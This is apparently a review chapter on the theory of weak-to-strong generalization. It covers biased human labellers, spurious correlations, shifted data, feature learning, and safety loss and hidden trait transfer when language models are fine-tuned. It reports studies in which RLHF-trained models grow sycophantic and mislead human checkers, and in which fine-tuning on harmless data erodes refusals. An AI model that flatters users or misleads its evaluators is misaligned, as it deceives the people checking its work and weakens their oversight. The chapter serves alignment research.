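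## Supervisors whose errors are systematic

Li and Cai had to invent the structure in their supervisors' errors, but human labellers also make systematic errors. People tend to prefer answers that match their views, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews evidence that this encourages sycophancy, a chat model's habit of agreeing with its user. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that labellers are more likely to believe a statement if it is worded confidently. Training a model on such judgements can make people worse at judging its output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people who checked a model's programs were wrong 31.3% of the time before the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and 45.7% afterwards.

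### Why averaging doesn't remove a bias

In most theorems about weak supervision, the teacher's errors come from random sources, such as noise in its training labels or the random weights of its first layer. These errors differ from one teacher to the next, so a student can average much of them away. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, a kind of average over possible teachers. But averaging does not remove an error that every possible teacher shares, such as overrating confident wording.

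Random errors are also easier to analyse, because a theorem needs only their variance. For systematic errors, it needs their direction too. Unlike most theorists, Li and Cai don't assume that errors average to zero or are independent of one another.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose each answer has two independent features of variance 1: its correctness x₁ and the confidence of its wording x₂. The true score is x₁, but the labeller gives

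x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1. The student fits these scores by least squares. The table gives its weight on wording (with the standard deviation across samples) and its average error, next to the error of a student that has only the correctness feature.

| Weak labels | Weight on wording | Error with both features | Error with correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
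| 100 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

An analyst with 20 labels might doubt that wording matters at all, but with 10,000 the effect is clear, and the analyst could easily conclude that confident wording is part of what makes an answer good. The extra labels reduce uncertainty about the bias without reducing the bias itself. The student that can't represent wording does far better, because the labeller's bias affects it only as extra noise. Early stopping removes teacher errors in low-variance directions, so it doesn't help here, where wording varies as much as correctness.

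The student does well on PGR, the usual measure of success. Its error is 0.25 and the labeller's is 1.25, so its PGR is 0.8 if the strong ceiling makes no errors. When the student is used as a reward model, picking the best of 100 answers by its score raises correctness by 2.2 standard deviations on average, but it also raises the confidence of the wording by 1.1, whether or not that confidence is warranted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process for agreement with the user, in which a reward model learns to favour agreement from biased comparisons and optimization then amplifies it.

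### A model of unbalanced groups

Cows usually appear in photographs of pastures and camels in photographs of deserts, so a classifier can get most of them right by looking at the background. This pattern is a spurious correlation, and the few cows in deserts form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes how spurious correlations affect a student in the proportional regime.

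In their model, the label depends only on a large number of core features (the animal). Both networks also have products of core features with a few group features (the background), and they may encode the background differently. The teacher fits noisy true labels by least squares, and the student fits the teacher's labels. Let *a* be the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, *b* its share of the unlabelled data and *t* its share of the test data. If the two networks encode the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, the errors are

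teacher: c × [k + (t − a)²m]

student: c × [1 + (b − a)²m]

Here *c* is the label noise variance times the number of core features, divided by the number of true labels. The number *k* is the teacher's number of group features plus one, and *m* is the squared distance between the groups in the teacher's features, divided by the variance within a group.

The mismatch term (b − a)² arises because the student has no feature for the teacher's version of the background, so it learns what the teacher predicts at the average background of the unlabelled data. Like any regression, the teacher's fit is most reliable at the average background of its own training data and gets less reliable further away, so the student does best when the two averages coincide.

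However, Liu and colleagues' formulas simplify the data. Their covariances describe inputs whose backgrounds all shift a little as the minority share grows, rather than a mixture of two distinct groups. The last two columns below show the errors for a true mixture, with a student whose own group features don't distinguish the groups. All errors are multiples of *c*, for k = 2, m = 20 and a balanced test set.

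| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, unlabelled data | Teacher, published formula | Student, published formula | Teacher, true mixture | Student, true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

In both versions, the student does best when the group shares in the unlabelled data match those in the teacher's data. An overseer who balances the unlabelled data can therefore end up with a worse student than one who leaves it as skewed as the teacher's. A fairness check wouldn't catch this, because the student in the second row has the same error on both groups.

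The versions give different results for the last row, Liu and colleagues' example of outright failure. By their formula, when the share is 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, the student is worse than its teacher whenever *m* exceeds 12.5(k − 1), however many weak labels it gets. In a true mixture, the student is never worse than its teacher on a balanced test set, provided the networks encode the background in unrelated ways and neither share exceeds 50%. Both formulas leave out the extra error near the double-descent peak, so they suit a teacher with many more labels than features.

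Even this model doesn't describe a labeller with a fixed bias, such as a taste for confident wording that doesn't fade with experience. Every error in the model is a multiple of *c*, which shrinks to zero as the teacher gets more true labels, and Liu and colleagues prove that a teacher with unlimited labels ignores the background. The errors that look systematic come from label noise, which an unusual background magnifies.

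### Four image benchmarks

In simulations with 2,048 core features, Liu and colleagues found that the student's gain over its teacher followed the predicted curves. They then trained linear heads on five frozen vision networks, paired as teachers and students. For each dataset, they tried a teacher trained on balanced data and one trained on the original skewed data, and raised the minority share of the unlabelled data. The theory predicts that the student's gain will rise with that share if the teacher was trained on balanced data and fall if it was trained on skewed data.

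| Dataset | Misleading cue | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: pairs whose gain rose | Skewed teacher: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind a bird | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ faces | Gender, when judging age | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene behind a cat or dog | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Background of an object | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

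Theory and experiment therefore agreed in direction for 68 of 80 comparisons. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the sizes agreed. They didn't estimate *m* or the overlap for the real networks, and the formulas give squared error, whereas the benchmarks measure accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to train the student on weak labels as usual, then retrain it on the inputs it is most confident about. The second round uses a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases, with a mean relative improvement of 4.3% on the faces, 7.0% on Waterbirds, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21%.

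The method needs no group labels. With a skewed teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the confident inputs came almost entirely from the majority group, so retraining on them moved the minority share back towards the teacher's, which is the right direction according to the theory. But Liu and colleagues chose the size of the subset and the shape of the loss by grid search, and any separate validation data came from a balanced set with true labels, which an overseer may not have.

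### Penalties and wide models

A student can learn to rely on a misleading feature even when its labels are right. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into a core part that determines the label and a spurious part that only correlates with it, such as a boat and the blue water behind it. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the object with an unrelated one, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

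In linear regression with more examples than features and no penalty, reliance is zero on average. For other penalties, Bombari and Mondelli derive a deterministic equivalent. If the features form many independent pairs, each with one core and one spurious feature of variance 1 and correlation ρ, it reduces to

reliance = τρ² / [(1 + τ)² − ρ²]

where τ is the effective penalty from the one-stage error formula, now with the ridge penalty included. For ρ = 0.8, reliance is 0.02 at τ = 0.01 and 0.11 at τ = 0.1. It peaks at 0.20 when τ = 0.6 and is back down to 0.05 at τ = 10. Ridge regression prefers two moderate weights to one large one, so at the peak it gives the core feature half its correct weight and the spurious feature a weight of a quarter. A very large penalty shrinks both towards zero.

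This complicates the advice to filter a teacher's noise with a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies where reliance on the background is still rising as the penalty increases. An ordinary test doesn't reveal this reliance, because the background helps prediction on test data with the same correlation.

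Wide models pay this price even without a penalty. When a random-feature model has many more units than examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with an extra penalty of

(μ₂/μ₁)² × (number of inputs) / (number of examples)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the sizes of the linear part and the remainder of each unit's output. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and tanh units, that is about 0.05, enough for noticeable reliance. Width doesn't appear in the expression, so once a model is this wide, making it wider adds no further reliance by this route.

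The theory correctly predicted the qualitative trends on real images. For zeros and ones in MNIST, coloured mostly blue or mostly red, linear regression's reliance on colour rose and then fell as the penalty grew. For boats and trucks in CIFAR-10, reliance on the background fell when Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds so that less of their variance lay in one direction. A two-layer ReLU network relied substantially on the spurious feature with almost no penalty, as the random-feature result suggests. None of these tests compared the trained network's reliance with a predicted amount.

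### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Experts also make more mistakes on material they don't know, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with an AlexNet teacher trained on ordinary photographs, which then labelled corrupted ones for a stronger pretrained student. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

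That count comes from averaging two experiments with quite different results. Students fell below their teachers on 6 types in the first experiment, which used AlexNet as it was, and had a negative PGR on 14 in the second, which used AlexNet with a retrained output layer. Most of the shortfalls were small. In the first experiment, only glass blur had a PGR below −2%.

The students recovered very little of the performance gap, which is more worrying. On low-contrast images, the teacher scored 9% and the strong ceiling was 52%, but the PGR was under 3%, compared with 74% on uncorrupted images. In the first experiment's six failures, the teacher was right on fewer than 11% of images, so the number of wrong labels may matter as much as any pattern in them.

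Natural shifts gave mixed results. On satellite images from a different period, the student scored 25.7% and its teacher 26.2%. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, the student beat its teacher by 3 points, but the ceiling was 51 points above the teacher. Under a shift, students also beat their teachers in all five text-classification experiments and both preference experiments, so weak supervision can still work on unfamiliar inputs.

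Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a method in which the student learns from several teachers and adjusts how much weight it gives each one as it trains, starting with inputs on which they all agree. RAVEN raised the average PGR on three natural image datasets from 1.8% to 16.1%, and cut failures on corrupted images from 14 to 2. Their explanation for its success assumes that the best teacher resembles the group. RAVEN would not correct an error that all the teachers share.

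### What the overseer has to find out

To use Liu and colleagues' formulas, an overseer needs the minority share in both datasets, the distance between the groups in the teacher's features, and the overlap between the two networks. They can measure these for a small model, but nobody can count the examples a human reviewer learned from. To use Bombari and Mondelli's formula, the overseer needs the covariances of the features with one another and with the true label, and must decide which features are spurious.

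If the bias is fixed, the overseer needs to know how much of it lies along the student's features, and hiring more labellers won't reveal that. Li and Cai point out that disagreements between supervisors don't show the error they share. If five reviewers all give half a point for confident wording, that bias causes no disagreement between them.

True labels would expose the bias. In the two-feature example, the overseer can regress the labeller's errors on wording across 100 answers with true scores, which estimates the bias as 0.5 ± 0.1. But someone first has to think of checking wording, and a random sample can miss a rare bias. If a bias affects 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

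A supervisor's bias is easier to find and correct when the features have names. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds reward models from a rubric of explicit criteria, so a bias toward one of them shows up as a weight. In a reward model fitted to preferences from the language model Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind those preferences discourage it. Penalising that criterion made ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked the text. A bias that the rubric doesn't represent is harder for the reward model to learn, as it was for the student without a wording feature, but the model can still learn some of it through correlated criteria.

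## Students that learn new features from weak labels

A student that can't represent confident wording doesn't learn its labeller's bias toward it, but this protection lasts only while the student's features stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can create new features, including useful ones. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues saw substantially larger weak-to-strong gains when fine-tuning changed the features than when it trained only a linear head.

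### What a frozen first layer cannot do

Suppose the true answer depends on a single hidden direction. Let z = θ·x be the input's coordinate along an unknown direction θ, and let the label be

y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For Gaussian z, this polynomial is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 3 or less, so its signal is purely of degree 4. Someone who knew θ could recover the polynomial from five noise-free examples.

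A student with fixed features cannot learn θ. Kernel regression on *n* examples can only combine *n* functions, one per example. If the inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions, the functions of degree 4 form a space of about 4.4 million dimensions. When the features are chosen without knowledge of θ, the *n* functions capture at most n/4,400,000 of the signal, averaged over possible directions. With 10,000 examples, that is at most 0.23%, however wide the network is.

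The same limit applies at lower degrees. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) combines earlier results to show that in the proportional regime, ridge regression on random features can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. Going beyond linear functions takes on the order of *d*² examples, where *d* is the input dimension.

A network that trains its first layer has to find only θ, which is 100 numbers, but the number of examples this takes depends on the training method. The last two rows of this table use rates from earlier work that *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) reports. These rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

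| Method | Examples needed for the degree-4 target | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | d⁴/24 | 4.4 million |
| Gradient descent on the first layer, one new example per step | d³ | 1 million |
| Methods that first transform the labels | d | 100 |

Plain gradient descent makes little progress here because a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with θ, and the pull towards θ is proportional to the cube of that correlation. Squaring the labels avoids this problem. Since y² tends to be large when z is far from zero, it is correlated with z², and a degree-2 signal is much easier to find. A target with a linear part is even easier to learn.

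### One large gradient step

Ba and colleagues worked out what a single step can do with true labels. They start from a random two-layer network, take one gradient step on the first layer, and then fit the second layer by ridge regression on new examples. The step changes the weights of unit *j* by approximately

(a constant) × (step size) × aⱼ × (average of label times input)

where aⱼ is the unit's initial output weight. All the units therefore move along the same line. The average of label times input points towards the linear part of the target, plus sampling noise. If the linear part makes up half of a noise-free target's variance and there are four times as many examples as inputs, the correlation with the true direction is about 0.82. For the degree-4 polynomial the average is pure noise, so one step finds nothing.

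If the step size stays constant as the network grows, the step reduces the error, but Gaussian equivalence still holds, so the network can't do better than the best linear function. If the step size grows with the square root of the number of units, each feature changes by about its original size, and the equivalence no longer holds.

Gaussian equivalence relies on the units' weight vectors being nearly orthogonal, but after a large step they all share a component along θ. Unit *j* computes roughly σ(κⱼz + ξⱼ), where κⱼ measures how far the step moved its weights and ξⱼ comes from its random starting weights. The nonlinear parts of the units' outputs now all depend on z, so the second layer can average out the ξⱼ and form a nonlinear function of z.

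The clearest case uses erf, an S-shaped function, as both activation and target. Averaging erf(√3·z + ξ) over a standard Gaussian ξ gives exactly erf(z). Ba and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks at least as fast as d/n, while the best linear function's error stays at or above about 9% of the null error. They prove a similar advantage for tanh, but only some pairs of activation and target qualify. Their experiments are all simulations.

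With weak labels, the average contains the teacher's labels, so the step turns the features towards the linear part of the teacher's function, including its bias. Moniri and Hassani use such a step to study a target with an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part, but a student that knows the hard part from pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher without losing the hard part. A student with trained features can therefore pick up a teacher's errors, as one with fixed features does, but it doesn't need to have the feature beforehand.

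### Hard signals that appear alongside easy ones

*From Linear to Nonlinear* follows the student's first layer over many steps. Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal is a fixed pattern for each class, while a hard signal is a pattern that can appear with either a plus or a minus sign. The teacher is a linear convolutional network that adds up a score for each patch, so anything it learns about a hard pattern with one sign gives the wrong answer when the sign flips. It therefore does no better than chance on inputs without an easy signal. The student has ReLU filters, so it can use one for a hard pattern and another for its negative.

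The student can learn the hard signal from inputs that contain both signals, because the teacher labels these correctly using the easy one. This changes the earlier conclusion about features that a teacher lacks. Reviewers who know nothing about timing attacks could still train a student to detect them if code with timing attacks often also has an obvious flaw.

In the paper's simulation, 40% of inputs have only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The teacher is right 85.1% of the time, almost exactly what one expects from guessing on the hard-only inputs. The outcome depends on the number of weak labels:

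- With 75, the student fits every label and does about as well as its teacher.
- With 2,000, it again fits every label but beats its teacher, because it memorises the wrong labels using the noise patches.
- With 20,000, it becomes nearly perfect early in training, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels. Its accuracy then falls as it learns to fit them.

The first two cases fall in the paper's data-scarce regime. There, whether overfitting is harmful or benign depends on the product of three quantities: the number of labels, the squared share of inputs with both signals, and a measure of the hard signal's strength relative to the noise. In the simulation this product is 0.5 with 75 labels and 13.5 with 2,000, but the theorem does not give the exact threshold. In the data-abundant regime, the theorem guarantees that a student stopped at the right time predicts the true label of every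 training input, including the mislabelled ones. The later decline appeared in experiments but has no proof.

The rise and fall doesn't require trained features. Suppose a linear student has two fixed features, one for the easy signal and one for the hard signal, each equal to +1 or −1 when its signal is present and 0 otherwise. With the same mixture of inputs, plentiful weak labels and squared loss, gradient descent raises both weights at first because both features correlate with the labels. The weight on the hard signal peaks at about 0.18 and then returns to zero, since the easy signal alone explains everything predictable in the teacher's labels. Without noise, the student classifies the hard-only inputs correctly while that weight is positive. The case for early stopping therefore carries over from the fixed-feature theory, although the ReLU student has to build the second feature itself.

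The paper also reports a test with ordinary networks on MNIST digits that were altered to match the theory. Each input is a pair of digits that are both odd or both even, the digits 4 to 9 are dimmed to 2% of their brightness, and the borders contain random noise. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, 2.0 points better with 1,500, and less than 1 point better with 2,000 or 2,500. Standard deviations across the five runs were as high as 4 points, and only the gain with 1,000 labels is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Zeinalpour and Najafi get a similar rise and fall from a linear student with fixed features, so the pattern isn't evidence that feature learning caused the gain.

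### Finding a direction in a known subspace

A pretrained language model has probably learned something relevant to a new task without having learned exactly how to do it. Awano and Suzuki represent this in a model of reward learning. The true reward is a sum of functions, one per task, and each function depends on one direction. They assume that pretraining has given the student three things:

- For each task, it knows a subspace of *s* dimensions that contains the right direction, but it doesn't know the direction.
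- It has a separate group of units for each task.
- The inputs it generates for the target task lie almost entirely in that task's subspace.

The teacher is a small network whose units all point almost exactly along the target direction. The student trains on a transformed version of the teacher's score, y·exp(y), after clipping extreme scores. The series expansion of y·exp(y) contains a y² term, which helps in the same way as squaring the labels.

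Awano and Suzuki prove that about s^(3/2) weak labels are enough for a fixed share of the student's target units to line up with the target direction. In their simulation, which has 1,024 inputs, a subspace of s = 128 dimensions and a target of degree 4, this is about 1,400 labels. By their estimate, the teacher's training method would need about 134 million true labels to find the direction. Both figures ignore constants.

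The theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to the teacher's level, so it doesn't show that the student beats its teacher on the target task. The student needs few labels because the inputs are restricted and the scores are transformed, not because the teacher is weak. The theorem includes a perfect teacher as a special case. The student learns a direction it didn't start with, but this doesn't overturn the fixed-feature conclusion that a student inherits the errors it can represent.

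The student also surpasses its teacher by keeping features for other tasks, which the teacher lacks. Awano and Suzuki prove that these features barely change if they overlap little with the target subspace and their tasks either have more units than the target task or count for less in the reward. In the simulation, the two tasks' directions had a correlation of 0.3. Target units that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the other task's units stayed near 1.0 with their own. With standard fine-tuning on true labels, the other task's units turned towards the target direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8. But standard fine-tuning also used inputs from all directions and untransformed labels, so the result doesn't show that weak labels themselves prevent forgetting.

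Keeping the features doesn't guarantee that the student can still do the other tasks. The theorems cover only the first layer, and Awano and Suzuki note that refitting the output layer to the weak labels by ridge regression would push the other tasks' output weights to zero.

Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data, but they connect it to Burns and colleagues' finding that students did better if they first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. This extra training might work by concentrating the student's inputs in the right subspace. Awano and Suzuki warn that it could also pull other tasks' units towards that subspace and weaken the protection against forgetting.

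### When the student needs pretraining

Yao and colleagues study a student that must learn a single direction from a random start, when the target has no linear or quadratic part. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that if the number of examples grows in proportion to *d*, the student learns essentially nothing, even from true labels.

They represent pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this is close enough to the true direction, the student starts in a region where the gradient points towards the truth strongly enough to outweigh the teacher's bias. Apart from a term that vanishes as *d* grows, the student's expected squared distance from the true direction is then at most

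q × (starting value) + (1 − q) × (floor)

where q falls from 1 towards 0 as training goes on. The floor rises with the step size and with the square of the teacher's bias.

This bound doesn't include the teacher's distance from the truth, so the theorem doesn't directly prove that the student beats the teacher. The region it guarantees is also tiny, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three activation functions Yao and colleagues worked out. The teacher in their main simulations is 60 degrees from the truth, so a student inside the guaranteed region would be far better than that teacher before training on any weak labels. The theorem would mainly ensure that training doesn't ruin the student. Simulations suggest that the real region extends to about 50 degrees.

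One simulation is more informative about learning from the teacher. Its student started with a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, lower than the teacher's 0.5, but beat the teacher when the learning rate was in the right range. This fits the earlier explanation of why pretrained students can escape the quadratic limit. If the errors of the starting direction and the teacher are unrelated, the direction halfway between the two has a correlation of 0.58 with the truth. The fixed-feature picture of a student moving from its pretrained state towards its teacher therefore still applies, but a bad start can now prevent learning altogether, which doesn't happen in linear regression with enough examples.

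Among these analyses, only Yao and colleagues' includes a large test on real pretrained networks, using 471 language-model snapshots. The paper's main text describes the networks as frozen, with a linear head on top, but its appendix refers to fine-tuning. If the networks were frozen, the experiments show that pretraining produces useful fixed features, but they don't test the theorem about a trained direction. A linear classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy in the setting mentioned in the first section, but only 44% to 66% in the other three. The pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%. Some of the linear classifier's advantage over pretraining loss as a predictor is unsurprising if the student is also a linear classifier on the same features.

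Pretraining isn't necessary for every task either. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* starts from random weights and can still beat its teacher, because gradient descent can detect the signals in the data from the start. Yao and colleagues accept such results and limit their claim to language models.

### Assumptions that replace frozen features

Each of these proofs allows the features to change, but relies on new assumptions about the data or the models.

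| Analysis | Added assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | The target has a linear part | One step finds no useful direction |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Many inputs contain both easy and hard signals | The teacher's labels say nothing about the hard signal |
| Awano and Suzuki | Every unit in the teacher points close to the target direction | A single badly aligned unit invalidates the bound |
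| Yao and colleagues | The inputs vary most along a direction close to the true one | The student starts outside the region where the proof works |

The second assumption is the easiest for an overseer to check. The overseer can collect inputs known to contain the hard signal and measure how often the teacher labels them correctly. In the paper's simulation, half of these inputs also have an easy signal, so the teacher should be right about 75% of the time. If code reviewers did no better than chance on changes that contain timing attacks, their labels would give a student nothing to learn from. *From Linear to Nonlinear* suggests selecting training examples that contain both kinds of signal, but someone would first have to recognise the hard signal.

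## Safety loss and hidden trait transfer in fine-tuned language models

Chat models can lose some of their safe behaviour when developers fine-tune them on harmless data, and student models can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Both findings were surprising, and they test how widely the fixed-feature picture applies. Nobody has fitted a proportional-regime formula to either one, so the test is only whether an overseer using a model with fixed gradient features would have expected them.

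### Why harmless data should leave safety alone

In the kernel regime, fine-tuning changes the output on an input x by Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the fine-tuning examples. When x is a request that the model should refuse, the refusal stays intact if K(x, xᵢ) is zero for every example, meaning that the gradient of the output at x is orthogonal to the gradient at every xᵢ.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues against assuming that fine-tuning will preserve safety just because a model has billions of weights. It measures safety loss by how far a model's answers to safety-relevant prompts diverge from its original answers. For a small weight change Δ, the loss is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of weight change affects those answers. The assumption seems plausible because, if only 1,000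 directions out of 1.7 billion matter, a random weight change has on average less than a millionth of its squared length in them.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small chat models and had another language model rate the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). These are the scores after training all the weights.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
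|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The calculation for random updates fails because gradients aren't random. The linearized model could still hold, because its kernel might link maths problems to refusals quite strongly. Of the three harmless datasets, the maths problems did the most damage to Qwen and the least to LLaMA, so nobody could have forecast the damage from the data alone. A kernel also depends on the network, but Springer and colleagues didn't compute one. The damage can be avoided. When they trained LLaMA with low-rank adapters (LoRA), the conversation summaries and the maths problems left its score at 1.10.

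### Drift that grows with the fourth power of time

Springer and colleagues' main argument concerns a subtler case, in which the first training step does avoid the sensitive directions. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time *t*, the weights have changed by about

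−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg.

Even if *g* has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition", which holds when a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity and *g* lies almost entirely outside them, but Hg does not. If γ is the size of the sensitive part of Hg, weighted by how much it affects the answers, the safety loss at time t early in training is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse.

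They attribute the drift to curved geometry and write that the weights would move in a straight line if the Fisher matrix were constant. But the same drift occurs in ordinary linear regression. Take two fixed features with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and suppose that safety depends only on the second weight. The labels have a covariance of 1 with the first feature and 0 with the second, so the first step doesn't change the second weight. As the first weight grows, the predictions become correlated with the second feature. Because the labels are uncorrelated with that feature, gradient descent lowers the second weight to compensate.

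| Training time | Second weight | Its square (proportional to safety loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.002 | 0.000005 |
| 0.2 | −0.009 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.018 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.099 |
| End of training | −0.67 | 0.444 |

The loss grows 14-fold between times 0.1 and 0.2, close to the 16-fold growth predicted by the fourth-power law, but only 5.5-fold between times 1 and 2. A fixed-feature model can therefore produce this law without any change in geometry. In this model, safety lasts only if every training example's gradient avoids the sensitive directions, not just the average gradient.

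Feature change matters more for defences. Some defences remove the part of each update that lies in the sensitive directions. This would work permanently if the features and the Fisher matrix stayed fixed. In a real network, however, the sensitive directions can rotate during training, and Springer and colleagues warn that a projection based on the original directions will then stop protecting the model.

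### What the safety experiments measured

None of their experiments tracked safety loss over time or measured γ, which they think would take too much computation. The fourth-power law and the claim that harmless tasks meet the condition it depends on are therefore both untested.

They did check whether sensitivity is concentrated. They compressed gradients from 100 safe answers to 4,096 dimensions and found that the eigenvalues of F fall off steeply. Some of this drop is automatic, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

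Springer and colleagues also computed ΔᵀFΔ from the actual weight changes in fine-tuning, with F taken from the original model. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. With LoRA it showed no clear relationship to harm. The score can only be computed after fine-tuning, because it uses the weight changes, although they present it as a forecast that needs only the fine-tuning data and F. It also assumes that the geometry stays fixed, so its success with full fine-tuning is evidence for the static picture they argue against.

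### Pretraining decides which features are cheap to change

Two models that refuse the same requests today may react differently to the same fine-tuning. Anguita and colleagues show how in their toy network, where each feature's weight is a product of two numbers, one from each layer. Among all the ways to fit the fine-tuning data, training picks the one with the lowest total cost. A small weight *z* on a feature costs about z²/(2s), where

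s = 2c(1 + ℓ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + a².

Here *b* is the feature's weight after pretraining, *c* is the overall size of the network's initial numbers, and *a* is the size of the later layer's numbers when fine-tuning starts. The balance ℓ runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the earlier layer started smaller.

With c = 0.01, ℓ = 0 and a = 0, *s* is 2.02 for a feature that pretraining gave a weight of 1, and 0.04 for one it didn't use. Fine-tuning penalises a small weight on the unused feature 50 times as much as the same weight on the old one, so it will reuse the old feature where possible. With a = 1, the ratio drops to 3 and most of pretraining's influence is gone. The balance ℓ affects fine-tuning but not which function pretraining finds, so testing the pretrained model's behaviour wouldn't reveal ℓ.

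Anguita and colleagues derive a formula for the error on the new task in the proportional regime. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general. Their set-up resets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, which removes the old behaviour, so the formula can't predict safety loss as it stands.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

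Cloud and colleagues discovered the second surprise, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers then names owls as its favourite animal more often, although owls never appear in the data.

Their explanation takes one training step and uses only the tangent-kernel expansion.

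1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes a small gradient step *u* that lowers some loss, such as the loss for failing to name owls.
2. On any input x, the two models' outputs now differ by about g(x)·u, where g(x) is the gradient of the output.
3. The student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, which moves its weights in the direction g(x) × (g(x)·u).
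4. The dot product of this step with *u* is proportional to (g(x)·u)², which is never negative. Since *u* points down the teacher's loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, to first order.

The argument holds whatever the subject of x, but it requires both models to start from the same weights. This makes the gap in their outputs depend only on *u* and gives both models the same gradients. If the student starts from different weights, the gap also includes every other difference between the networks, and the dot product can have either sign.

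In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) express this argument in terms of kernels for a digit classifier with extra, untrained outputs. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student copies only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classifies digits better than chance. The influence passes through the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share, and too few extra outputs create a bottleneck.

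The guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher's step reduced. Suppose the teacher raises two weights by 1 each and an overseer cares about the second. If the gradient on the unrelated data is (2, −1), the student's step is proportional to it. That step has a positive dot product with the teacher's step, but it lowers the second weight.

### Many steps and noisy labels

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee alignment after the first step. The guarantee does extend to later steps if the gradient features stay fixed. After *k* steps with a small learning rate η, the student has copied a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k of *u* along a direction with variance λ. This is the same early-stopping formula as in the random-feature models.

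*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding et al., 2026) tested this formula on Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher was the model with a fixed vector added to its activations. The student was the same model with its weights frozen, and it could learn only a vector added in the same layers. It trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for 500 number sequences. After 10,000 steps, it had recovered 99% of the teacher's vector along the directions that affect the numbers most and 77% along those that affect them least. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the one the fixed-feature formula predicts.

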